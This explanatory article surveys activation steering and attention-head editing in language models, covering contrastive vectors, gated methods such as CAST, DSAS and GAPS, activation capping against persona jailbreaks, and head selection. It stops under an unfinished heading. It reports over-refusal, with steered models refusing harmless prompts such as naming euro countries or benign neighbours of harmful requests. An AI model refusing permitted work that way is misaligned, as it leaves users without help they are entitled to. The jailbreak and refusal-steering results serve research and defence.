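# Steering activations and editing attention heads to control language models

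## What does it mean to steer a language model from the inside?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers the model computes as it runs. The more familiar methods are prompting, which changes the input text, and fine-tuning, which uses further training on chosen examples to change the weights, the stored numbers that earlier training produced. Steering leaves both the input text and the weights unchanged. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's behaviour to a journey over a landscape, where fine-tuning reshapes the ground, a prompt sets the starting point, and steering deflects the path.

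The technique grew out of interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. Researchers who find a part of a model that seems to drive a behaviour, such as refusing a request or flattering the user, can try strengthening or weakening that part. Some use dynamic steering, which adds to or limits the model's internal numbers only when a signal triggers it. Others use head modification, which rescales, redirects, rewrites or retrains a few of the model's attention heads. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose parts combine their results by addition, and both methods depend on this.

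### How a transformer adds up its answer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token again and again. It begins by looking up a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each token in a table. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019 that early steering experiments used, each vector holds 1,600 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and every layer contains an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set it out, neither block replaces the vector x that it receives. Each computes an update, and the model adds the update on:

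x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each token has its own, and at any layer it equals the token's original vector plus the output of every block so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another only through it. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. In most steering work, this list is the token's residual stream vector at that layer.

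Information moves between tokens only in the attention blocks. Each block contains many attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each token, which are shorter vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then takes the weighted average of the values. If two tokens have the values (10, 0) and (0, 10) and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the result is (9, 1), mostly a copy of the first. A fourth matrix, the output projection, converts the result back to the full width of the stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which tokens a head copies from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies.

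Standard code hides how independent the heads are. It stacks the short results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies that by a single large output matrix W. Elhage and colleagues cut the matrix into blocks, one for each head, and the product falls apart into a sum:

W [r₁, r₂, …] = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …

Here r₁ is the short result of the first head and W₁ is that head's block of the matrix. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) similarly expresses a whole layer as a sum. The new stream equals the old stream, plus one contribution from each head, plus the feed-forward output. A researcher can halve, double or delete one head's term without changing what the other heads in that layer contribute.

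The feed-forward block handles each token separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to get a list of "neuron" values, and multiplies those by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of this as a memory lookup, in which each neuron detects a pattern and the block adds that neuron's stored vector in proportion to the match. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. Because the step from stream to scores is linear, the primer can write the scores as a sum of direct contributions, one from each head and each feed-forward block, plus one from the original token vector.

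Because each head's output is added to the residual stream, a head is easy to edit on its own, but the edit can still affect other parts of the model. Models rescale the stream before each block by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the contributions separate cleanly only if one treats that factor as a constant. Later layers also take the edited stream as their input, so an edit in layer 10 will change what the heads in layer 11 compute. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that later components can even compensate for a head that someone has removed.

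### Probes and ablation

Two tools help researchers decide what to edit. The first is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is the activation and w and b are learned so that a high score means, for example, "this statement is true". An accurate probe shows that the information is present in h, but not that the model uses it.

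Ablation tests more directly whether a model uses a component. The researcher removes the component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset, and checks what gets worse. Zeroing removes the contribution more completely, but researchers also use the average because zeroing can give later layers a stream unlike any that arises in normal running. In an early study that Kadem and Zheng recount, Michel and co-workers zeroed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that removing a single head usually made little difference. This doesn't show that most heads are unnecessary, because when two heads do the same job, deleting both may do serious harm even if deleting either one alone has almost no effect.

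In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) treat a probe's results as evidence of correlation and require a causal claim to be backed by an experiment that stimulates or suppresses the activity the probe reads. They also warn that a direction that works well for reading a property may fail to control it.

### Building a steering vector

The standard recipe comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which later papers often cite under the first author's earlier surname, Rimsky. They took multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. "Yes" counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, and "no" does not. They ran the model on each question twice,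 once with each answer letter at the end, and recorded the residual stream at that letter in one chosen layer. With n questions, and with h⁺ and h⁻ for the two recordings, the steering vector is the average difference:

v = (1/n) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻) = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Pairing helps isolate the behaviour. Suppose that each activation is roughly the sum of a part due to the question's topic and wording, a part due to the behaviour, and noise. Both members of a pair share the first part, so subtraction cancels it, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise. This leaves whatever differs consistently between the two sets, which can include accidents of format. If the same letter always stood for the behaviour, the vector might partly encode "A rather than B", so Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised the letters in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*.

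To steer, the researcher adds the vector back while the model is generating text:

h ← h + αv

The steering strength α sets the size of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. Panickssery and colleagues applied the push at every token after the user's prompt.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a hypothetical model whose activations have only two numbers. For two questions about flattery, the flattering answers give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 4), with mean (4, 2.5). The frank answers give (2, 2) and (2, 4), with mean (2, 3). The steering vector is the difference between the means, (4, 2.5) − (2, 3) = (2, −0.5).

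Suppose a new prompt produces the activation h = (1, 3). Suppose also that the rest of the model computes a score s by subtracting the second number from the first, and gives the flattering answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Without steering, the score is −2 and the probability is 12%. With α = 1, the activation becomes (3, 2.5), the score 0.5 and the probability 62%. The probability is 95% with α = 2 and about 1% with α = −1. Each unit of α adds 2.5 to the score, whatever the starting score.

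Real models have thousands of dimensions and many non-linear steps after the edit, so it isn't obvious that steering should work. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in activation space. If so, moving an activation along one of these directions strengthens or weakens the concept. Ostermann and colleagues rely on a weaker claim, that the structure is often close enough to linear for such edits to have predictable effects. The approximation has limits in practice. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, and they kept the multiplier α within a modest range.

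Researchers can also delete a direction. The projection operation in Zou and colleagues' paper subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

h ← h − (h·v / v·v) v

For the toy activation (1, 3) this gives about (0.76, 3.06), which has no component left along v.

### Static and dynamic steering

Static steering adds the same vector at the same strength for every input and every token. In the toy model, a prompt with the activation (4, 1) starts with a 95% chance of flattery, and adding v unnecessarily raises that to over 99%. A prompt at (0, 7) starts near zero, and adding v raises its chance to only about 1%. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises contrastive activation addition for not accounting for how much of the behaviour the model already shows, so α alone doesn't determine the result.

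In dynamic steering, the timing, strength, direction or location of the edit depends on the current activations. Projection is a borderline case, because the direction stays fixed while the amount removed varies with h. Zou and colleagues gave clearer examples in 2023. One of their operations pushes an activation further in whichever direction it already leans along v. Another replaces the fixed vector with a "contrast vector", the difference between the activations that the same input produces under two opposing prompts. They found contrast vectors much stronger than fixed ones, but contrast vectors require extra computation for every input. Many later systems add a gate, which is a rule that turns the edit on, off or partly on.

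### What changes, and for how long

An edit to activations lasts only as long as the researcher keeps adding the vector, which is why Ostermann and colleagues call steering local and reversible. An edit to weights persists until someone restores the old values. Researchers can edit attention heads either way. Halving a head's output as the model runs gives the same results as permanently halving its block of the output matrix.

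Researchers can also train only a few chosen heads or layers and freeze the rest of the model. In a version of this, Zou and colleagues attached small matrices to the attention weights and trained them until the model's activations matched those that steering would have produced. The matrices can then be merged into the model, so the steering adds no computation at run time.

Activation edits and weight edits can have the same effect. Adding a fixed vector at every token is equivalent to changing a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output. Conversely, if a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, changing the matrix by ΔW gives (W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx, which shifts the activation by ΔWx, an amount that varies with the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) develops this into a first-order equivalence, which holds for small changes but may fail for large ones. Activation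 edits placed using this equivalence came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while adjusting 0.04% as many parameters. Calling something an activation edit or a weight edit therefore describes how it is applied and how long it lasts more than what it can achieve.

### Where the method came from

Researchers were moving along directions inside networks before today's language models existed. By the mid-2010s, image researchers had found that shifting a generator's internal vector could put a smile on a face. In 2017, Radford and co-workers controlled the sentiment of generated text by fixing the value of a single neuron. In 2022, Subramani and co-workers extracted steering vectors from a frozen language model, but they had to run a new optimisation for each one.

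In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) dropped the optimisation. In their method, activation addition, they ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference near the start of a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unedited model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". This example was hand-picked as the best of three. In a more systematic test, GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings in more than 90% of completions when a wedding vector was added at the best layer, against about 2% without it.

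Within months, Zou and colleagues extended this work to honesty, power-seeking, emotion and other traits, under the name representation engineering. They treated reading a concept and controlling it as parts of one project, and found that 5 to 128 examples were typically enough to extract a direction. Contrastive activation addition followed at the end of 2023. It used hundreds of pairs of prompts instead of Turner's one, and was tested on seven behaviours in Llama 2 chat models, which had already been through safety training. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when the vector was added and fell to 0.45 when it was subtracted. On the same kind of test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the probability began at 0.63 and fell slightly whether the vector was added or subtracted.

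Steering was attractive partly because it needed little compute or data. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, without the backward passes through the network that training needs. A handful of examples could be enough to start, and the model didn't have to be retrained. The change also seemed easier to understand. Fine-tuning changes a great many weights at once, whereas a steering vector is one direction, at a known layer, with a name that a person chose. Ostermann and colleagues also hope that steering will be easier to understand, but they caution that changing a behaviour doesn't prove that anyone has understood the reasoning behind it. Tan and colleagues found that the same vector can help on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others.

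Steering also requires the ability to record and alter a model's activations at a given layer. Turner and colleagues pointed out that commercial interfaces, which accept and return text, generally don't allow this. The method is therefore available to developers working on their own models and to anyone using a model whose weights are public. Customers who use a closed model over the internet can change only the prompt and whatever settings the provider exposes.

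## How does a system decide when and how strongly to steer?

Static steering adds its vector to every text, including text that needs no correction. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) added a refusal vector to a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 1.8B, to make it refuse harmful requests. The model also refused to name two countries that use the euro. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) built a vector to steer a model away from the subject of bananas, then applied it to a prompt about an old man in a forest who had two sons. The model continued with a programming sentence about creating an instance of a "User" class.

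A smaller steering strength would do less harm to the story, but it would also do less about the bananas. Dynamic methods ease this conflict by computing part of the edit from the current activation. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write two of the best-known methods in a common form:

h ← h + α g(h) v

Here v and α are the steering vector and its strength, as before. The gate g(h), a number from 0 to 1, sets the fraction of the push that the model receives. If g(h) always equals 1, this is the same as static steering.

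### CAST: a yes/no gate

Lee and colleagues' conditional activation steering (CAST) uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v produces refusals. They built it by attaching refusing and complying openings, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me", to 100 ordinary instructions. The condition vector c detects harmful prompts. To build c, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random harmless instruction. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, centred the averages, and took the direction of greatest variation as c.

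To compute the gate, CAST projects the current activation onto c and measures the cosine similarity between the activation and its own projection:

proj(h) = (h·c / c·c) c

g(h) = 1 if cos(h, proj(h)) > θ, and 0 otherwise

This similarity is just the size of the cosine of the angle between h and c, so the length of the activation doesn't matter. Suppose that c = (1, 0) and the threshold θ is 0.5. The activation (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and a similarity of 0.6, so the model gets the full push. The activation (1, 7) has a similarity of 0.14 and gets nothing. (In practice Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a squashing function, which makes the scores more predictable.)

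They chose the layer, the threshold, and whether to steer above or below it by trying many combinations and keeping the one that best separated the two sets of training prompts. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the resulting rule switched steering on when the similarity computed from the layer 7 activation was below 0.048. The rule is based only on which side of the threshold the harmful training prompts fell, not on a definition of harm.

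CAST worked well on new prompts of the same kind. Hermes 2 Pro refused 19% of 450 harmful prompts without steering and 83% with CAST, while its refusals of 500 harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Qwen 1.5's refusals rose from 46% to 91% on harmful prompts and from zero to 2.2% on harmless ones.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026), which reran CAST from its official code to compare it with a weight-editing method, reports that CAST checks whether to steer only once, while the model processes the prompt. If an innocent prompt leads to an answer that turns harmful halfway through, this version of CAST won't start steering. A system could in principle repeat the check at every token.

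Developers can also combine conditions. For example, a rule might make the model refuse if a prompt resembles either hate speech or a request for a legal opinion. Developers can also reverse a comparison to select everything outside a category, so a health assistant could answer health questions and refuse the rest. Lee and colleagues found that such restrictions worked better for categories whose meaning was far from that of the others. In their experiments, confining a model to hate speech blocked other topics more effectively than confining it to legal opinions, which overlap more with ordinary requests.

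### DSAS: a sliding scale

With a yes/no gate, a borderline case gets either the full push or none. Dynamically scaled activation steering, or DSAS, uses the output of a probe instead. At each steered layer, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train a logistic regression, a linear probe whose score passes through an S-shaped function σ to give a value between 0 and 1:

g(h) = σ(w·h + b)

The model then uses a blend of the original activation and the fully steered one, T(h):

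h ← (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h)

If the underlying method adds a fixed vector, so that T(h) = h + αv, the blend simplifies to the common form, h + α g(h) v. A token that the probe scores at 0.9 gets 90% of the full addition αv, and one scored at 0.05 gets 5%. The blend also works with steering methods more complicated than adding a vector.

DSAS needs three sets of examples. The toxicity experiments used 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic sentences that defined where the steering should lead, and 32 other non-toxic sentences that it should leave alone. The probe learns to tell the toxic sentences from this last set. Training used the average activation of each sentence, because individual tokens had no labels and a toxic sentence can begin harmlessly. At run time, though, the probe scores one token at a time. This mismatch could matter, but the steering still improved in practice.

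The test prompts came from a different collection than the training sentences. For each method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the lowest toxicity they could reach within two limits on capability loss. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, could fall by at most 3%.

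| Toxicity of continuations | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Fixed vector | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Same vector with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

The last two rows make the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the gate. Adding it cut the remaining toxicity by 23% to 37%. A gate doesn't guarantee a better result, since CAST did much worse on Gemma than a fixed vector with no gate. The CAST row is harder to interpret, though, because CAST also uses a different vector.

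The method depends on the probe. If the two kinds of text aren't linearly separable at some layer, the probe's output there stays near 0.5 and every token is steered at about half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this a safe failure because it amounts to ordinary static steering, but it also brings back the problem the gate was meant to solve. In the banana experiment, they therefore steered only at layers where the probe was more than 75% accurate. With this version, the model wrote that the old man in the forest had many children and loved them very much.

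### SADI: an edit that takes its direction from the input

CAST and DSAS change the size of the push but always push along the same v. Wang, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, let the direction vary as well. Their method, SADI, begins with contrastive pairs, each made of a question with a right answer and the same question with a wrong one. It averages the difference between the two activations at the last token, across all layers, and keeps the K elements with the largest differences. These elements get a 1 in a mask M, and all others get a 0. For a new input with activations A, the edit is

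A ← A + δ(A ⊙ M)

where ⊙ means multiplying element by element and δ is the strength. The edit therefore multiplies the selected elements by 1 + δ and leaves the rest alone. With δ = 0.5 and M = (1, 0, 1), the activations (2, −1, 3) become (3, −1, 4.5). An input with the activations (−2, −1, 0.2) becomes (−3, −1, 0.3), so its first element moves the other way. The contrastive pairs determine only where the edit applies, and the input supplies the direction.

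SADI has no gate, so it edits every input. It amplifies the existing values of the selected elements. The formula doesn't guarantee that this moves the model towards the right answer, so experiments have to show whether it helps.

Wang and colleagues tried SADI on the residual stream, on neurons in the feed-forward blocks and on the outputs of attention heads. It worked best on heads. On Llama 2 7B Chat, average accuracy over seven multiple-choice tests was 64.9% without steering, 66.1% with SADI on the residual stream, 68.4% with a fixed contrastive vector and 70.1% with SADI on heads. When the model wrote out its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, editing the residual stream cut a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 66.5% to 25.4%, while editing heads raised it to 76.6%.

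An ablation study tested the choice of heads and the adaptive direction separately. On StoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, full SADI scored 79.8%. Applying the adaptive edit to random heads gave 71.9%, and applying a fixed vector to the chosen heads gave 69.4%. The adaptive edit on random heads beat the fixed vector on chosen heads in all five tasks, though sometimes by less than a point. In these tests, adapting to the input mattered at least as much as choosing the right heads.

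The best number of heads and the best steering strength differed from task to task, and some combinations reduced accuracy to zero on COPA, which asks the model to choose between two possible causes or effects. Guessing would score 50%, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. Wang and colleagues recommend tuning both settings on held-out examples of each task, which limits how far SADI can adapt to unexpected kinds of input.

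### GAPS: a gate for every dimension

When CAST or DSAS acts, it pushes on every dimension of an activation, and in Gemma-3 4B each activation has 2,560. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that most of this is unnecessary, because some dimensions carry no information about toxicity and others carry it but already have values typical of harmless text. Pushing the second group further only moves the activation away from the range in which the model normally works. GAPS adds two gates that select which dimensions to steer.

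The separability gate m_sep removes uninformative dimensions once, in advance. For each dimension it uses the AUROC, which is the probability that a random toxic example has a higher value there than a random harmless one. A dimension with no information scores 0.5. The gate keeps a dimension if

|AUROC − 0.5| > 7σ₀, where σ₀ = √((N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12 N₁N₂))

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of toxic and harmless examples, and σ₀ is how much the AUROC would vary by chance in an uninformative dimension. With 700 examples of each kind, the gate keeps dimensions that score below about 0.39 or above 0.61. The toxicity experiments used 5,000 of each, so the gate excluded only dimensions that scored between roughly 0.46 and 0.54.

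The posterior gate m_post runs at every token. It models each dimension's values as two bell curves, one for toxic text and one for harmless text, with means and spreads estimated from the examples. It opens for a dimension only if the current value is more likely under the toxic curve. The full edit is

h ← h + α g(h) (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

Here g(h) can come from either CAST or DSAS.

In a hypothetical example, the activation has four dimensions, there are 700 examples of each kind, and every bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. Because the spreads are equal, the posterior gate depends only on which mean is closer. The steering vector is the harmless mean minus the toxic mean, α is 1, and the DSAS probe gives g(h) = 0.8.

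| Dimension | Toxic mean | Harmless mean | v | AUROC | Current value | Change with DSAS alone | Change with GAPS added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.92 | 1.8 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0.92 | −0.7 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.53 | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.08 | −0.5 | +1.6 | +1.6 |

Dimensions 1 and 4 are informative and look toxic, so both methods push them. Toxic text has lower values in dimension 4, so the separability gate has to accept scores far from 0.5 in either direction. Dimension 3 looks slightly more toxic than harmless, but its AUROC of 0.53 is too close to chance to pass the gate. Dimension 2 is informative and already near its harmless mean of −1. DSAS alone would move it from −0.7 to −2.3, well past that mean, whereas GAPS leaves it unchanged. The final activation with GAPS is (0.2, −0.7, 0.4, 1.1).

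Fereidouni and colleagues tested this on 500 prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, with ten continuations each and a capability budget much like the one for DSAS. Unsteered Gemma-3 4B wrote toxic continuations 6.52% of the time. DSAS alone reduced this to 3.52% (176 of 5,000 continuations), and adding both GAPS gates reduced it to 0.48% (24 of 5,000). Most of the gain came from the posterior gate, since DSAS with only that gate reduced the rate to 1.26%.

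Tuning the cut-off explains little of the improvement over DSAS. They chose 7 using this same setting, but the other cut-offs they tried, from 5 to 9, gave between 0.40% and 0.70%. The narrow range of tests is a better reason for caution. The second model, Qwen-3 1.7B, was smaller still, and the posterior gate alone (1.86%) did better on it than both gates together (2.32%). The only other task was to stop the models from mentioning seven everyday concepts, such as "balloon" and "church". With both gates, the models still mentioned these 49% to 61% as often as before.

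### Capping: a limit instead of a push

All of these methods need a value for the strength. Activation capping instead sets a limit on the activation, and the further the activation goes past the limit, the larger the edit. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Assistant Axis* to stop chat models from slipping out of character.

Researchers had three open models play 275 roles, such as editor and ghost, and recorded the average activation for each role. They then subtracted the average over all roles from each model's average activation when it answered as itself. This gave a direction they called the Assistant Axis, where a higher value means behaviour closer to the model's usual helpful persona. In simulated conversations, coding questions kept the models near the Assistant end, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about whether the model was conscious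 moved them away from it. The further a model was from that end, the more likely it was to comply with a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

Pushing constantly towards the Assistant also reduced harmful answers, but Anthropic, where three of the researchers work, explains in its summary of the study that this risks hurting the model's abilities. Capping acts only when the activation falls below a threshold τ:

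h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, then ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, called its projection. Despite its name, the cap sets a lower limit, τ, on this projection. Suppose that τ is 5. If the projection is 2, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the edit adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so the edit leaves the activation unchanged.

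To choose the threshold τ, Lu and colleagues collected projections from 912,000 responses and compared four percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was close to the average projection of normal Assistant responses, so some ordinary replies must fall slightly below the threshold and get a small push. Capping one layer wasn't enough, and the best results came from capping layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

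With these settings, steering cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks told the model to adopt a persona that would comply. (Anthropic's summary puts the fall at roughly 50%.) Without steering, they had succeeded at least 65% of the time, so a quarter or more still worked after the cut. Performance held up on all four capability benchmarks, which covered following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU Pro), school mathematics (GSM8k) and emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench).

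Lu and colleagues chose the combination of threshold and layers that did best on these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the reported figures probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. They also replayed several conversations with the cap on. In one, the uncapped Qwen had told a user with growing delusions about AI consciousness, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model hedged and gently encouraged healthier behaviour. But the users were largely simulated, and none of the models was a frontier system or ran in a reasoning mode.

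The axis also measures distance from the Assistant, which isn't the same as harm. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, but both had drifted about equally far, so a cap would pull both back.

### Steering towards several goals at once

A developer who wants a model to answer in Arabic, formally, and without toxic language can add one vector for each goal, but this can work poorly when the vectors' strengths are constant. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (October 2026), Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues combined nine languages with 14 behavioural directions, such as funny or serious, in nine models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Vectors with constant strengths averaged 49.6 out of 100 on a score that combines success at each goal with the relevance of the answer. The score is a harmonic mean,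 so one weak part lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average (90 and 30 give 45 instead of 60).

Part of the trouble is that each vector changes the activation that the others act on. Gurgurov and colleagues keep a fixed direction d for each goal a, and train a gate for it at every layer:

h ← h + Σₐ (wₐ·h + bₐ) dₐ

Each gate is a linear function of the current activation, as in a probe, but no S-shaped function keeps it between 0 and 1. It can grow large, or turn negative and steer in the opposite direction. Training adjusts only w and b to make the model assign a higher probability to example answers that meet the goal. An extra penalty pulls each gate towards a typical working strength, because otherwise the gates tend to shrink until they have almost no effect.

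Gates trained separately for each goal and then combined scored 64.8. Separate training is a weakness because each gate learns from activations that no other vector has altered. When Gurgurov and colleagues continued training the gates together, with all the edits active, the score rose to 82.5, compared with 72.4 for prompting the model for both goals.

Joint training made the gates in Llama 3.1 8B more active at the same time. It also made them more likely to have opposite signs, with one gate adding its direction to the activation while another subtracted its own. Two gates had the same sign in 71% of cases before joint training and 39% afterwards. A gate for German, for instance, can learn to compensate for how a gate for step-by-step reasoning changes the activation.

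However, joint training has to be repeated for every combination of goals and every model. Models steered with joint gates also still lost some knowledge. Across four tests and two Llama models, accuracy averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with joint gates and 41.6% with constant strengths.

### When the gate is wrong

A gate is a detector built from two sets of examples, such as toxic and harmless text. The DSAS probes for toxicity learned from 64 sentences. Text in real use will often resemble neither set, and it will contain the two kinds in different proportions. The posterior gate in GAPS, for example, assumes that toxic and harmless text are equally common. If toxic text averages 1 and harmless text −1 along one dimension, both with a standard deviation of 1, the gate opens for 84% of toxic tokens and 16% of harmless ones. If only one token in a hundred is toxic, about 95% of the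 gate's openings are mistakes. Fereidouni and colleagues note that a developer could make the gate stricter by changing the assumed proportions, but they left the study of this to later work.

Lee and colleagues measured low rates of mistaken refusal on harmless prompts like the one about the euro, which do not resemble harmful requests. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test. They started with 50 harmful prompts that each model had answered. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten similar but harmless prompts. Half of the harmless prompts kept the structure of the original request, and half reused its key words in an innocent question.

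On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST raised the refusal rate for the harmful prompts and their variants from 31% to 82%. But the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered fell by 26.3 points, from 97.1% to 70.8%. With static steering, which has no gate, it answered only 47.8%. CAST's gate mistook more than a quarter of the harmless neighbours for harmful prompts, most often those that shared only the structure of a harmful request. On Mistral 7B, the share answered fell by only 7.8 points, so the same method can produce a much better detector in one model than in another. The errors on Llama were also easy to miss, because its MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points. MMLU consists of exam questions, which don't resemble jailbreaks.

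## How are the right attention heads found and changed?

Most gated systems edit the residual stream, which also affects information unrelated to the target behaviour. Editing a few attention heads is narrower, and in the SADI experiments it worked better than editing the stream. The hard part is choosing the heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them, which allows about 178 million sets of three, so researchers usually score each head and edit the highest-scoring ones.

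A head's attention pattern is a poor guide to what the head does. Kadem and Zheng describe experiments where very different attention patterns produced the same predictions, and others where removing heads with high attention weights made little difference. Most methods therefore score a head by its output or by the effect of changing it.

### Ablating and probing each head

The simplest way to score heads is to ablate them one at a time and record how much worse the model does on a test set. This overlooks heads whose loss other heads can compensate for. It can also pick the wrong heads for steering, because amplifying a head that a behaviour depends on doesn't necessarily produce the behaviour.

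Probing takes less compute, because one pass over the examples records every head. To look for truthfulness, a researcher runs the model on true and false answers, saves each head's output at the last token, and trains a separate linear probe for each head on four-fifths of the examples. Each head's score is its probe's accuracy on the remaining fifth. A high score doesn't show that the model uses the information. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) add in *Causal Head Gating* that the result depends on the type of probe, because a simple probe can miss information that is there and a complex one can learn accidental patterns.

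### Swapping a head's output between two runs

Causal mediation tests whether a head's output can bring about a behaviour. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used it to study how models pick up a task from examples. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a model will usually continue with "dirty". If someone shuffles the answers, so that "hot" goes with "small", the examples no longer show the task and "dirty" becomes less likely. Todd and colleagues ran the model on shuffled prompts, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back:

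effect = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

They repeated this for all 448 heads of the model GPT-J and kept the ten with the largest average effect across tasks. Adding together those heads' average outputs for one task gave a "function vector". When they added it to prompts that contained no examples, average accuracy on six simple tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average residual stream from the same layer gave only 9.5%, so choosing heads mattered a great deal here. (All the test questions were ones the model could answer when it had ten examples.)

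This measure relies on a single correct word, which a behaviour such as writing in verse doesn't have. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, extend the method to whole responses. They ask the model "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?" and save both answers. Then they run the prose prompt again, replace one head's output with its value from the verse prompt, and compute

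effect = log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

Both probabilities are conditional on the prose prompt and the swapped head. At this stage the model only assigns probabilities to two existing answers, so nobody has to judge a new response for each head. The difference without any swap is the same for every head, so leaving it out doesn't affect the ranking.

Testing every head separately takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all heads from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each head's output by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the difference in log probability is to that output. In the steering tests, it did as well on average as testing each head separately.

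The heads found by swapping depend on the prompts. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared swapping with a search for heads whose outputs are similar whenever the concept is the same, regardless of the language or whether the question is multiple-choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two methods had no heads in common in their top 20 and six in their top 100.

The two methods gave different results when used to steer the model towards the opposite of "salty". A vector built from ordinary English examples with the swapping method's heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but one built from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Vectors from the similarity method's heads raised the probability of "sweet" in both cases, by 49 and 35 points. The swapping method found heads with a strong effect,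 but their outputs carried the format of the examples as well as the concept.

### Matching a head's output to words

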